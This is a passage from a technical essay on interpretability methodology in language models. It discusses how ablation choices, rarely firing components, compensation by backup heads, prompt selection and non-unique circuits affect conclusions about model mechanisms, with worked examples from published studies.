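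| Method | Value inserted | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Exactly 0 |
| Mean over the study prompts | 0 | Exactly 0 |
| Mean over wider text | A constant, usually small | The effect of adding that constant |
| Resampling from the study prompts | 0 | Exactly 0 |
| Resampling from wider text | 0 or a full activation, depending on the donor prompt | 0, or the effect of adding that activation |
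| Optimal ablation | A constant fitted to the study prompts | Exactly 0 |

None of these numbers is the effect given firing.

**Zero ablation** is easiest to interpret when a silent component outputs exactly 0, because ablating it then changes nothing on silent prompts, and only prompts where it fires can contribute to the average. Mueller (2024) notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers generally consider the method unprincipled for units whose default value is not 0, and gives sparse features as a case where it is reasonable. If a neuron with a smooth activation function counts as silent at −0.08, zeroing it still changes its output. The effect is probably small, but may not be if a researcher zeroes thousands of such neurons at once.

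The problem is worse for a component that is never near 0. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that help four language models judge whether a statement is true. They compared pairs of statements that differ only in the fact asserted. Let $m$ be the midpoint of a neuron's activations on the two statements, and let $\Delta$ be its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the one being tested. Setting the activation to $v$ gives a "dose" of

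$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, 0 puts it at the midpoint of its values on the two statements, and −1 gives it its value on the other statement. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on the false version. Zero ablation on the true statement gives $\lambda = -5$ and moves the neuron from 6 past 4 to 0. This is three times as far as a swap would move it, so the model may receive a strong signal that the statement is false. If the neuron is at 0 on both statements, $\Delta = 0$ and the dose is undefined, because the pair contains no signal to remove.

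**Mean ablation** behaves much like zero ablation when a component's mean activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drops in grammar-test accuracy that the two methods caused. The drops correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models whose mean activations were within about 0.0001 of zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the means were often significantly different from zero.

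If the mean comes from wider text, the method inserts activity into a silent component. Suppose the legal-Latin neuron fires on 1% of user prompts, where its activation of 10 adds 5 to the logit of "corpus", and its effect is proportional to its activation. Its mean activation over user traffic is 0.1. Inserting this mean on an arithmetic prompt raises the logit of "corpus" by 0.05, so the measured effect is −0.05, even though the neuron only ever raises this logit.

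A mean over the study prompts causes a different problem when the neuron sometimes fires. Suppose that the researcher tests the same neuron on a random sample of user traffic, using the logit of "corpus" as the outcome. The effect is 4.95 on firing prompts and −0.05 on silent ones, and the average is

$$0.01 \times 4.95 - 0.99 \times 0.05 = 0.$$

This cancellation happens whenever the outcome is proportional to the activation, because a component's activations differ from their mean by zero on average. Zero ablation would give 0.05. The cancellation may not occur if the neuron helps on some prompts and hurts on others, as it can when the outcome is the correct answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. It also doesn't occur if the researcher measures only the size of the change, as Li and Janson do with a loss between the normal and ablated outputs.

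The result of **resample ablation** depends on the donor, the prompt that supplies the replacement value. If every donor is another arithmetic prompt, the legal-Latin neuron stays at 0 and the effect is exactly 0. If the neuron fires on the donor, the ablation inserts a full activation, so the model might process a sum with the neuron's response to *habeas corpus*. Li and Janson call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information about the actual prompt.

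Mueller and colleagues pair each prompt with a fixed counterfactual version instead of drawing a donor at random. An argument for this approach is that a component only receives values that it would really take. But a component that responds to Latin still stays silent on arithmetic prompts, because a sum with different numbers contains no Latin either.

Random donors also add noise. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, a donor from a balanced set is equally likely to come from the same class of statement, which changes little, or from the opposite class, which reverses the signal. Researchers therefore need to average over several donors.

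**Optimal ablation** uses the constant that least harms performance on the study prompts. Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean. For a silent ReLU neuron that mean is 0, and the model ablated to 0 already matches the full model perfectly, so there is nothing to improve. Other constants might do equally well if the model ignores the neuron on arithmetic, so the fitted value contains no information about court opinions.

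The same thing happens with a head that writes a constant vector on every study prompt. Optimal ablation inserts that vector and gives an effect of 0, even if zeroing the head would ruin the output. The method measures how much the component's variation across the study prompts matters on those prompts.

Optimal ablation reduces spoofing. For the median component on the indirect-object task, the loss increase under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the increase under mean ablation and 17.7% of the increase under resample ablation. Li and Janson attribute all of the extra loss under the other methods to spoofing, since the optimal constant contains no information about the prompt.

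The replacement value can matter even more in circuit tests, which ablate nearly the whole model at once. When *Through the Looking Glass* kept only the components it had identified and replaced everything else, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases under zero ablation and 3% under resample ablation. The paper attributes the higher figure to zeroing components that normally push against the predicted token. Zero, mean and resample ablation of only the identified components gave results within seven percentage points of each other.

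### A component that fires once in 10,000 prompts

Suppose that a component fires on 1 in 10,000 user prompts and is at exactly 0 on the rest. When it fires, it raises the log-probability of the correct next token by 5 nats. A nat is a unit of natural logarithm, so this makes the token $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable. Under zero ablation, the average effect over user traffic is

$$0.0001 \times 5 = 0.0005 \text{ nats}.$$

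A researcher who ranks components by average effect would probably discard this one. The small average is correct, but it combines a large effect with a low firing rate. A component that fires on every prompt and adds 0.0005 nats each time has the same average.

With 1,000 random prompts, the chance that the component never fires is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. There is a 9% chance that it fires exactly once, which gives an estimated average of 0.005 nats, ten times the true value. A study of this size therefore either gives 0 or overestimates the average at least tenfold, although the estimates from many such studies would average to the true value.

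The usual error bars don't reveal the problem. If all 1,000 effects are exactly 0, their standard deviation and standard error are also 0, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0. This interval looks perfectly precise but excludes the true average.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one firing, the researcher needs $n$ large enough that $0.9999^n \leq 0.05$, which is about 30,000 prompts. That sample would contain three firings on average, too few to estimate the effect of ablation when the component fires if that effect varies much between contexts. A million prompts would contain about 100 firings. The researcher could find the firing prompts with normal runs and ablate the component only on those, because zero ablation has no effect on the others.

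Resampling makes a small study harder to interpret. If each of the 1,000 prompts gets one random donor from user traffic, the component could fire on either the prompt or the donor. The chance that it fires on none of the prompts or donors is about 82%. If it fires only on a donor, resampling could produce an effect of −5 nats on a prompt where the component was naturally silent. A researcher who had not recorded the activations might conclude that the component was harmful there.

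### The rule of three

A sample with no firings still limits how common firing can be. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no firings in $n$ independent random prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for small $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the statistical rule of three, if an event occurs zero times in $n$ trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$. For zero firings in 1,000 random user prompts, that limit is 0.3%. The component in the example fires 30 times less often than that, so zero firings are consistent with its rate.

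The rule holds only for independent random draws from the target distribution. If 75,000 prompts were a random sample of arithmetic questions, zero firings would suggest a firing rate below 0.004% on arithmetic, but would give no limit for user traffic. For a neuron that never fired in the 20 million tokens that Voita and colleagues used, the rule would give a limit of about 1 in 7 million tokens. That limit would be too low, because tokens from the same document tend to share a subject and so aren't independent. If a neuron responds to one rare subject, the number of documents matters more than the number of tokens.

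A study of many components needs a stricter limit, because the 5% risk of error applies to each component separately. If a million features each fire on 0.3% of prompts, about 50,000 will be silent throughout a random sample of 1,000 prompts.

An upper limit on the firing rate does not by itself limit the average effect. A component that fires on 0.3% of prompts could have an average effect of 0.015 nats or 0.3 nats, depending on whether it contributes 5 nats or 100 when it fires. The researcher can get a limit by choosing a bounded outcome, such as the probability of the correct answer, for which a single effect must lie between −1 and 1. Zero firings in 1,000 random prompts then means the average effect under zero ablation is between about −0.003 and 0.003, provided that silence means exactly 0. The component could still completely determine the answer on the rare prompts where it fires.

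### Components that fire without a visible effect

A component can also be active on the study prompts and still have an ablation effect near zero. One reason is that later layers compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this compensation by ablating the layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, one at a time, on 1,209 factual prompts.

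They compared two measurements. The direct effect is how much a layer's output adds to the predicted token's logit when all later layers are held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers can change in response, as in an ordinary ablation. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer might also disrupt later computation, but it was smaller on most prompts and layers. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logits, so a layer that directly adds 3 logits would have a total effect of only about 0.9.

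In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads called name movers help write the correct name on the indirect-object task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that ablating all three reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs reduced the logit difference by a further 0.57.

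The backups need not detect that anything is missing. Ahmad and colleagues argue that components of this kind are counterweights, which already oppose the upstream signal in the normal model. In their true-or-false experiments, a downstream component's contribution was roughly

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose applied to the upstream neurons and $\gamma_r$ is negative for a counterweight. If $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$, the counterweight contributes −2 in a normal run and 1 when the upstream signal is gone. The ablation effect shrinks by 3 although the counterweight follows the same rule throughout. Of the 81 downstream components tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. This is good evidence against a special repair process in that task, but the researchers do not rule out components elsewhere that become active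 only after an ablation.

Redundancy can hide a component's effect even when no other component compensates for its removal. Mueller gives the example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would break the bottle, so stopping one child makes no difference. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The same can happen when two neurons feed a third whose response levels off. If one is removed, the other still drives the third close to its maximum.

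*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) gives a simple numerical example. Suppose a model answers B whenever a score is negative, and two components each contribute −0.5, for a total of −1. Ablating either one leaves −0.5, so the answer is still B and accuracy does not change. The change in score does show the component's contribution, so part of the problem is measuring accuracy instead of the score. Replacing one component's contribution with +1 from another prompt raises the score to 0.5 and flips the answer. A component that looks dispensable under ablation can therefore look decisive under patching.

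Pre-emption differs in its timing. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Stopping Billy changes nothing, because Suzy's rock pre-empts his, and stopping Suzy doesn't save the bottle, because Billy's rock then hits it. Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as pre-emption. In GPT-2 Small, the name movers correspond to Suzy and the backups to Billy, so ablating either group alone can understate what that group can do.

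### Recording activations as well as effects

To tell a silent component from one whose effect is hidden, researchers should record its activation on every study prompt alongside the ablation effect. The recorded pair narrows down the explanation:

| Activation | Ablation effect | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Silent on every prompt | Zero | No evidence about the component's role when it fires |
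| Silent on every prompt | Not zero | The replacement value changed the output |
| Fires on some prompts | Zero on those prompts | Compensation, redundancy, pre-emption, an unsuitable outcome measure or no contribution |
| Fires on some prompts | Not zero on those prompts | The component's activity affects the outcome, though spoofing may account for part of the change |

Researchers should also report the average effects for firing and silent prompts separately. The silent prompts act as a control under zero ablation. If silence means exactly 0, any non-zero effect on those prompts points to an error in the code.

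The recording has to cover every token position. Guo and colleagues show that a linear probe reading only a prompt's last position predicts no change from ablating a feature that never fires there, even if the feature strongly affects the answer from an earlier position. The start of the prompt can matter too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes 62 features in Llama-3.1-8B that fire almost exclusively on the marker that begins a text. Such features could fire on every prompt that includes the marker, but on very few tokens.

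A feature can activate strongly but have little effect on the output. In an illustrative example, Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ablated two sparse features separately. One ablation changed the model's internal state four times as much as the other but barely affected the probability of "Turkish". The smaller change raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. Judging by activations alone, we would have picked the wrong feature as more influential. We also cannot tell from a feature's effect alone whether it fired.

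If a component fires but its effect is near zero, further experiments can distinguish between the possible explanations. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests that later layers compensate. To look for duplicates, researchers can test whether ablating components together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the three name movers and eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, find on this circuit that testing components separately can hide or exaggerate a component's importance when that importance depends on the state of other components.

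Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, its individual ablation effect and the model's sensitivity to it, so no score based on these measurements can tell them apart. They instead ablate a known set of components first, then measure how much each remaining component's ablation effect grows. On the indirect-object task, this method had a 0.941 chance of ranking a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head, compared with 0.665 for the best method that measured only the intact model. Adding ordinary prompts would not help detect a backup that becomes active only when other components fail, unless some of those prompts cause that failure.

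## Evidence that findings about mechanisms change with the prompts

Interpretability studies, like clinical trials, have eligibility criteria that determine which cases their results cover, although researchers rarely use the term. Researchers write prompts from templates, pair each prompt with an altered copy, and leave out inputs that the model handles badly. Each of these choices gives some prompts no chance of entering the study. When researchers have varied the prompts but kept the task the same, the mechanisms they found have often also changed.

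### How researchers choose prompts

Circuit studies usually generate their prompts from templates. Rai and colleagues build their indirect-object sentences by filling in names from a fixed list. Templates make the task clear, but they exclude almost everything else that people write. The arithmetic prompts also require every number to be a single token, and of the three models tested, only Llama's vocabulary represents most two- and three-digit numbers that way. A component that helps only with numbers spanning several tokens therefore cannot affect the results.

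Researchers then pair each prompt with a corrupted version, which supplies the replacement activations. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) describes the aim as removing the key cue that guides the model to its answer. A prompt might place the medicine in box D and the rose in box C, then ask what box D contains. Rai and colleagues corrupt such a prompt by changing only the letter in the question to that of a box the prompt never mentions.

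Matched pairs isolate the components that use the cue, but they miss components whose activation is the same in both versions, because swapping a value for an identical one changes nothing. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) warns that patching overlooks even critical parts of a circuit if their activations vary between pairs but not within them. For example, a component that detects that a text lists objects in boxes could fire on every study prompt and still go untested, so a record that a component fired does not prove that the researcher tested it.

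Researchers also exclude inputs on which the model performs poorly, since a circuit can't explain an ability that the model lacks. Rai and colleagues apply this filter to whole tasks. GPT-2 Small scored 0% on arithmetic and at most 54.6% on the box prompts, so they left both tasks out. A stricter filter would drop each prompt that the model gets wrong.

Either filter makes mistakes hard to study. Rai and colleagues cite earlier work that found models get balanced parentheses wrong when faulty mechanisms outweigh sound ones. The faulty components might matter most on the prompts that a filter removes. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem on most of its tasks by testing whether a circuit reproduces the model's own answer, right or wrong.

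The faithfulness formula also gives researchers a reason to select prompts, because it divides by the gap between the full model's score and the fully ablated model's. On one multiple-choice marketing question from Wu and Barez, the full model scored −0.04, the model given the corrupted prompt scored −0.16, and a circuit scored 0.10. Faithfulness was 2.15, as though the circuit had recovered more than twice the model's behaviour, largely because the gap was only 0.12. Ordinary questions often lack the large gaps and stable scores that carefully built templates tend to produce.

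Each of these criteria can cause a deterministic violation of positivity of participation, and adding more prompts from the same template and filter would not fix it.

### Moving a circuit to new prompts

Rai and colleagues tested how much the template matters by writing 32 variants of four tasks: indirect object identification, entity binding (the objects in boxes), addition, and sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list. Each variant kept the task but changed the form of the prompt, for example by adding a third person, using the passive, replacing the names with "Person X" and "Person Y", or asking about a different position in the list of boxes. The researchers ran the variants on GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wherever a model could do the task.

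For each variant they discovered a circuit from 600 prompts, keeping the 5% of edges that appeared to matter most. They then tested it on 200 prompts from another variant and compared it with the circuit discovered on that variant. If $C_i$ is the circuit from variant $i$ and $D_j$ is the set of test prompts from variant $j$, the shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j),$$

where $f$ is faithfulness. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds a noise floor, which the researchers estimated by repeatedly resampling the test prompts. The median floor was 0.056. These are the outcomes for the 136 pairs of variants, adding up the three models:

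| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways. One of the largest drops came from Qwen on lists of eight boxes. On prompts about the eighth object, the circuit discovered with those prompts scored 0.93, but the circuit discovered with prompts about the first object scored 0.27. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-object circuit's score on its own prompts, but the detailed results give 0.80.) The eighth-object circuit did transfer to first-object prompts, where it scored 1.22. A researcher who used only first-object prompts would have found a circuit that seemed faithful but explained little of the model's behavior on eighth-object prompts.

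In the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the change was between names and letters (in all three models), between three-person prompts and prompts with an extra sentence, or between positions in the list of boxes. Rai and colleagues treat these pairs as their best evidence for different mechanisms within a task. But the transferred circuits in these pairs still scored between 0.39 and 0.96, so they recovered a good part of the model's behaviour. One of the 14 shortfalls was 0.059, just above its floor of 0.053.

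High faithfulness also doesn't guarantee that a circuit describes a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of addition and entity-binding prompts and found one circuit for the mixture in Llama. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition, the same as the dedicated addition circuit's, and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.60 for the dedicated entity-binding circuit. The two dedicated circuits scored only −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both dedicated circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither, so it was mostly the two mechanisms combined.

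The result depends partly on the discovery method. With a cruder way of estimating each edge's importance, the circuit for the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding. The result also depends on the proportions of the mixture. In GPT-2 Small, a circuit found on mixed indirect-object and sequence prompts did about as well on the indirect-object task as a dedicated circuit once that task made up 40% of the prompts. The researchers warn that discovery may only partly recover a mechanism that few of the prompts use. Adding a handful of court opinions to 75,000 sums would therefore give a legal-Latin neuron a chance to fire, but averaging over the whole set could still hide it.

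### Reasons a circuit may fail to transfer

In some of Rai and colleagues' pairs, a failed transfer may be a positivity violation, meaning that the first set of prompts never activated certain components, so discovery left them out of the circuit. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they measured attribution scores (estimates of how much each edge contributes) and faithfulness, neither of which shows whether a component fired.

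A component could be active on both variants but fall below the 5% cut-off on one. It could also have the same activation in both members of every matched pair on one variant. To distinguish these cases from the component being inactive, a researcher would need to record activations on both variants and split each component's effect by firing rate.

Some circuits may also transfer badly because the discovery method found a poor circuit. In GPT-2 Small, on prompts with an extra sentence, the circuit discovered on those same prompts scored 0.56, while the circuit discovered on indirect-object prompts that name the subject first scored 0.89. A difference in faithfulness therefore doesn't necessarily mean a difference in mechanism. The noise floor doesn't account for poor discovery, because it comes from resampling the test prompts and leaves the circuit fixed.

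Wu and Barez found similar instability on a much smaller scale. Their search for the circuit behind GPT-2 Small's answer to a single indirect-object prompt failed on the prompt itself but succeeded on some paraphrases of it. They attribute such failures to noisy gradients and to methods that score edges one at a time.

Rai and colleagues also caution that a drop may reflect a harder task. GPT-2 Small was right on about 99% of two-person prompts but 60.8% of three-person ones. Difficulty is a less likely explanation for Qwen's drop on lists of boxes, since the model's accuracy was at least 96% at each of the three positions reported.

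Comparing the edges of two circuits doesn't establish whether the mechanisms differ either. Pairs of circuits that failed to transfer in both directions shared 30% to 48% of their combined edges, but even circuits discovered from two halves of the same variant shared only 58%. Random sets of edges would share 2.6%. On sequence completion, some of Llama's circuits shared just 40% and still transferred in both directions.

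Other researchers disagree about the importance of changes in the circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that templates for subject–verb agreement fell into two clear groups in GPT-2 Small, each with its own circuit. Because the number of possible templates is unlimited, the paper concludes that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible to find.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that different-looking circuits can perform the same computation. When the researchers changed only how common the words in the prompts were, they found different circuits, but these transferred with an efficiency of 0.81 to 0.99. To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small models to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one, depending on the first token. The method detected the two routes in all six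 models that had learned them separately. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, varied reasonable choices in the analysis and obtained circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for subject–verb agreement that generalised well to other templates and to natural sentences. Most small changes to the original template left the circuit's performance between 81% and 88%, compared with 83% before, but adding an adverb just before the verb was an exception. Activations from more complex templates worked in the simplest template, but activations from the simplest template did not work in the more complex ones. We therefore can't assume that every change of wording requires a new circuit, or reliably predict which changes will.

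### Rules that appear only on unfamiliar inputs

Rai and colleagues varied prompts that their models could already handle. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied model behavior outside the training data. They trained 270 transformers, with one to three layers each, to judge whether strings of parentheses were valid.

Two rules fit the training data equally well. The counting rule accepts a string with as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The researchers used 1,000 test strings like "())(()", which pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule.

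All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but their results on unfamiliar strings differed. Sixty-six accepted every unfamiliar string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule would. Many of the others fell in between.

Eighteen models followed a rule the researchers had not planned for, accepting any unfamiliar string that began with an opening parenthesis and rejecting the rest. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, where its accuracy is about 75% because it accepts all the valid strings but also half of the invalid ones. Evaluating the models on familiar strings alone would have given no evidence of the rule.

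All 18 had a single layer, and the researchers had trained them without weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights. Li and colleagues suspect the rule comes from a circuit left over from early training, and that the rest of the network suppresses this circuit on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. They didn't isolate the circuit. If they are right, it may be active on familiar strings too, with other components overriding it. The example therefore illustrates hidden behaviour, but not necessarily a silent component.

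They also ran an ablation that replaced the attention weights in every head at once with equal weights on all earlier positions. This removes each head's attention pattern but leaves its other parts unchanged. The ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often had a large effect on unfamiliar strings. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24.

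The low correlation means that a model's ablation result on familiar strings poorly predicted its result on unfamiliar ones. This may be partly statistical, since effects on familiar strings were so small that they varied little between models. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar inputs and fail on unfamiliar ones.

Removing the same attention patterns can therefore have different effects on different kinds of input. As in the earlier example of Latin in law and botany, a study needs firing prompts of each kind.

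### Attention patterns that predicted behaviour

Li and colleagues could often predict which rule the same models would follow on unfamiliar strings from their attention on familiar ones. Some attention heads distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. They predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule if at least one of its heads did this on 80% or more of the relevant familiar strings.

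Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings, as predicted. The test flagged 68% of the models that rejected most of these strings, so a model can apparently follow the nesting rule without any head that shows the pattern.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the attention pattern carried information beyond the training settings. When the predictor had seen other models with the same settings, a predictor using only the settings had a 95% chance of ranking a random nesting model above a random non-nesting one, compared with 85% for one using the attention pattern. On settings the predictor had never seen, the settings-based method fell to 54%, close to chance, while the method based on the attention pattern reached 73%.

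The approach also worked on a more language-like task. Li and colleagues studied 79 six-layer models that turn statements into questions. The grammatical rule is to move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, which is "does" in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". A model that had learned to move the first auxiliary would move "doesn't" instead. Both rules gave the same answer on the training sentences. Among the models that later followed the grammatical rule, 85% had a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary on those sentences, and 76% of all models with such a head followed the rule.

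These heads predicted the models' behaviour but didn't necessarily cause it. In the question models, ablating them changed the average probability of the correct auxiliary on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point. In the parentheses models, one type of head supported the nesting rule. Another type worked against the rule, even though models that had it tended to follow the rule. A researcher who relied only on ablation would have discarded a useful predictor.

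A narrow prompt set can therefore provide information about other inputs, even when an ablation on the same prompts does not. But Li and colleagues had hundreds of models and knew the possible rules in advance, so they could check which patterns went with which behaviour. Someone studying a single deployed model usually can't do that. The familiar strings also contained misplaced parentheses, which the heads could respond to. Arithmetic prompts contain no legal Latin, so observing a legal-Latin neuron on them would not provide a similar clue.

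### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

Even on a fixed prompt set, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score may not be the better of two. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. On 100 other prompts, they resampled everything outside the circuit and measured how often its answer matched the full model's. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score does worse on the second measure.

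The table gives the share of misranked pairs among circuits from four automated discovery methods, on four tasks in pretrained language models. Each column corresponds to one ablation that Geng and colleagues used to calculate faithfulness.

| Discovery method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
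| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |

When resampling misranked a pair of circuits, the one it preferred was worse by only one or two percentage points on average. With 100 test prompts, each prompt counts for one point, so chance probably explains some of these reversals. Zero ablation could be much further off, preferring circuits that were worse by an average of 11.75 points among the Edge-SP pairs it misranked. However, the comparison favours resampling, because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to decide which circuit was better.

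They trace the problem to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit normally receive signals from components outside it, and the test replaces those signals. A circuit can then score well because it works with the replacements, even if it doesn't reflect how the model normally works. To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. They could try up to 50 restorations per pair, so the result shows that changing the context can reverse a ranking, but not that context distortion caused 96% of all misrankings.

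Even if researchers select prompts on which a component fires, the component may not fire in the ablated run if the test replaces most of its inputs, or it may respond to signals that it would never receive from those prompts. Recording activations only in the normal run would not reveal either problem.

### Several circuits for one prompt set

Suppose the prompts cover every relevant input and the score ranks circuits correctly. There may still be more than one right answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input $X$ is either 0 or 1, two components $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is

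$$Y = A \lor B,$$

which is 1 if either component is 1. If the researcher sets excluded components to 0, a circuit containing only $A$ reproduces the output perfectly. So does one containing only $B$, and so does the pair. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$.

More prompts cannot help, because the two values of $X$ are the only possible inputs, but a different intervention can help. If the researcher sets $B$ to 1 when $X$ is 0, the full model's output changes to 1, but a circuit containing only $A$ still predicts 0. Testing every possible prompt therefore does not guarantee a unique explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found the same ambiguity in small trained networks, where several circuits could reproduce the behaviour with no error.

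Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 Small by repeating the search with a penalty for reusing edges. On the indirect-object task, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each chose the correct name every time even when all other edges were set to zero. The circuits shared 96 edges, while two random selections of those sizes from the model's 32,491 edges would share about 46. Across 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

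The choice of outcome accounts for part of this variety. A circuit passed the test if it gave the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one, which is much easier than reproducing everything the model predicts. Using another discovery method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to get the task right with circuits that had to match the model's full output distribution. The least similar pair overlapped by 6.4% under the easier requirement and 34% under the stricter one.

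When Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the sentences, a detail that shouldn't matter, one standard method returned different circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in three families of pretrained models and found that alternative groups were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and rarer when it had high confidence. Keeping only the prompts a model handles well could therefore make its mechanisms look more unique than they are.

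One circuit in Chen and colleagues' work has only three edges, which run from the input to the first feed-forward block, then to an attention head in the eleventh layer, and then to the output. On its own, this circuit chose the correct name 86.7% of the time. The three edges also appeared essential. Removing them from the circuits the researchers had already found cut average accuracy to 52.3%, and new searches that excluded them found no circuit with accuracy above 80%.

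But when the researchers separated the prompts that name Mary first from those that name John first, they found a small circuit for each order that worked well without any of the three edges. The edges had seemed indispensable only because the prompt set mixed both orders.

### One head over a whole training distribution

The attention head in the three-edge circuit, head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small (layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero), was already well known. Several early studies of narrow tasks had found that it systematically favoured the wrong answer and classed it as a "negative" head. On the indirect-object task, it lowers the score of the correct name.

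In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) instead studied the head on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages built to resemble GPT-2's training data. They found that it mainly prevents unwarranted repetition. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because it has just appeared. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

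Suppressing repeated words helps on some prompts and hurts on others. In the indirect-object task, the correct answer is a name that has already appeared, so suppressing it hurts. In ordinary text, a strong prediction that a word will repeat is often wrong, and the head improves the model's predictions overall. An ablation study on the indirect-object task alone would correctly measure a harmful effect there, but it would not show that the head is harmful in general.

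To check how much of the head's behaviour this account explains, McDougall and colleagues built an ablation that removes everything except copy suppression. At each position, it keeps only the head's attention to words that the model is already predicting strongly, and only the part of the output that lowers those same words' scores. They compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from mean-ablating the head's direct contribution to the output:

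$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\mathrm{copy\ suppression\ kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\mathrm{mean\ ablation}}} = 0.769.$$

Here $\overline{D}$ is the average distance between the normal and ablated output probabilities. If copy suppression were all the head did, keeping only copy suppression would leave the predictions unchanged and the result would be 1. By this measure, copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect across the dataset.

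Half of the head's total benefit to the model came from the 5% of predictions it affected most. The researchers sampled cases from that 5% and classified 80% of them as copy suppression.

Copy suppression may explain why the three-edge circuit predicts the right name. With all the other edges set to zero, the head has no information about which words to attend to, so it should attend equally to every position. "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so the head should suppress "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. In the full model, the head instead attends to the name that the model is about to predict and suppresses that one. If this is right, the circuit gets the correct answer by using the head in a way that the full model normally does not.

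McDougall and colleagues did not explain exactly when copy suppression switches on or how strongly it acts, and they left almost a quarter of the head's measured effect unexplained. Their evidence also comes from text like GPT-2's training data, which may differ from what users type. It took a full paper to reach this level of detail for one of the 144 attention heads in a small model.

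## How epidemiologists check overlap between treated and untreated groups

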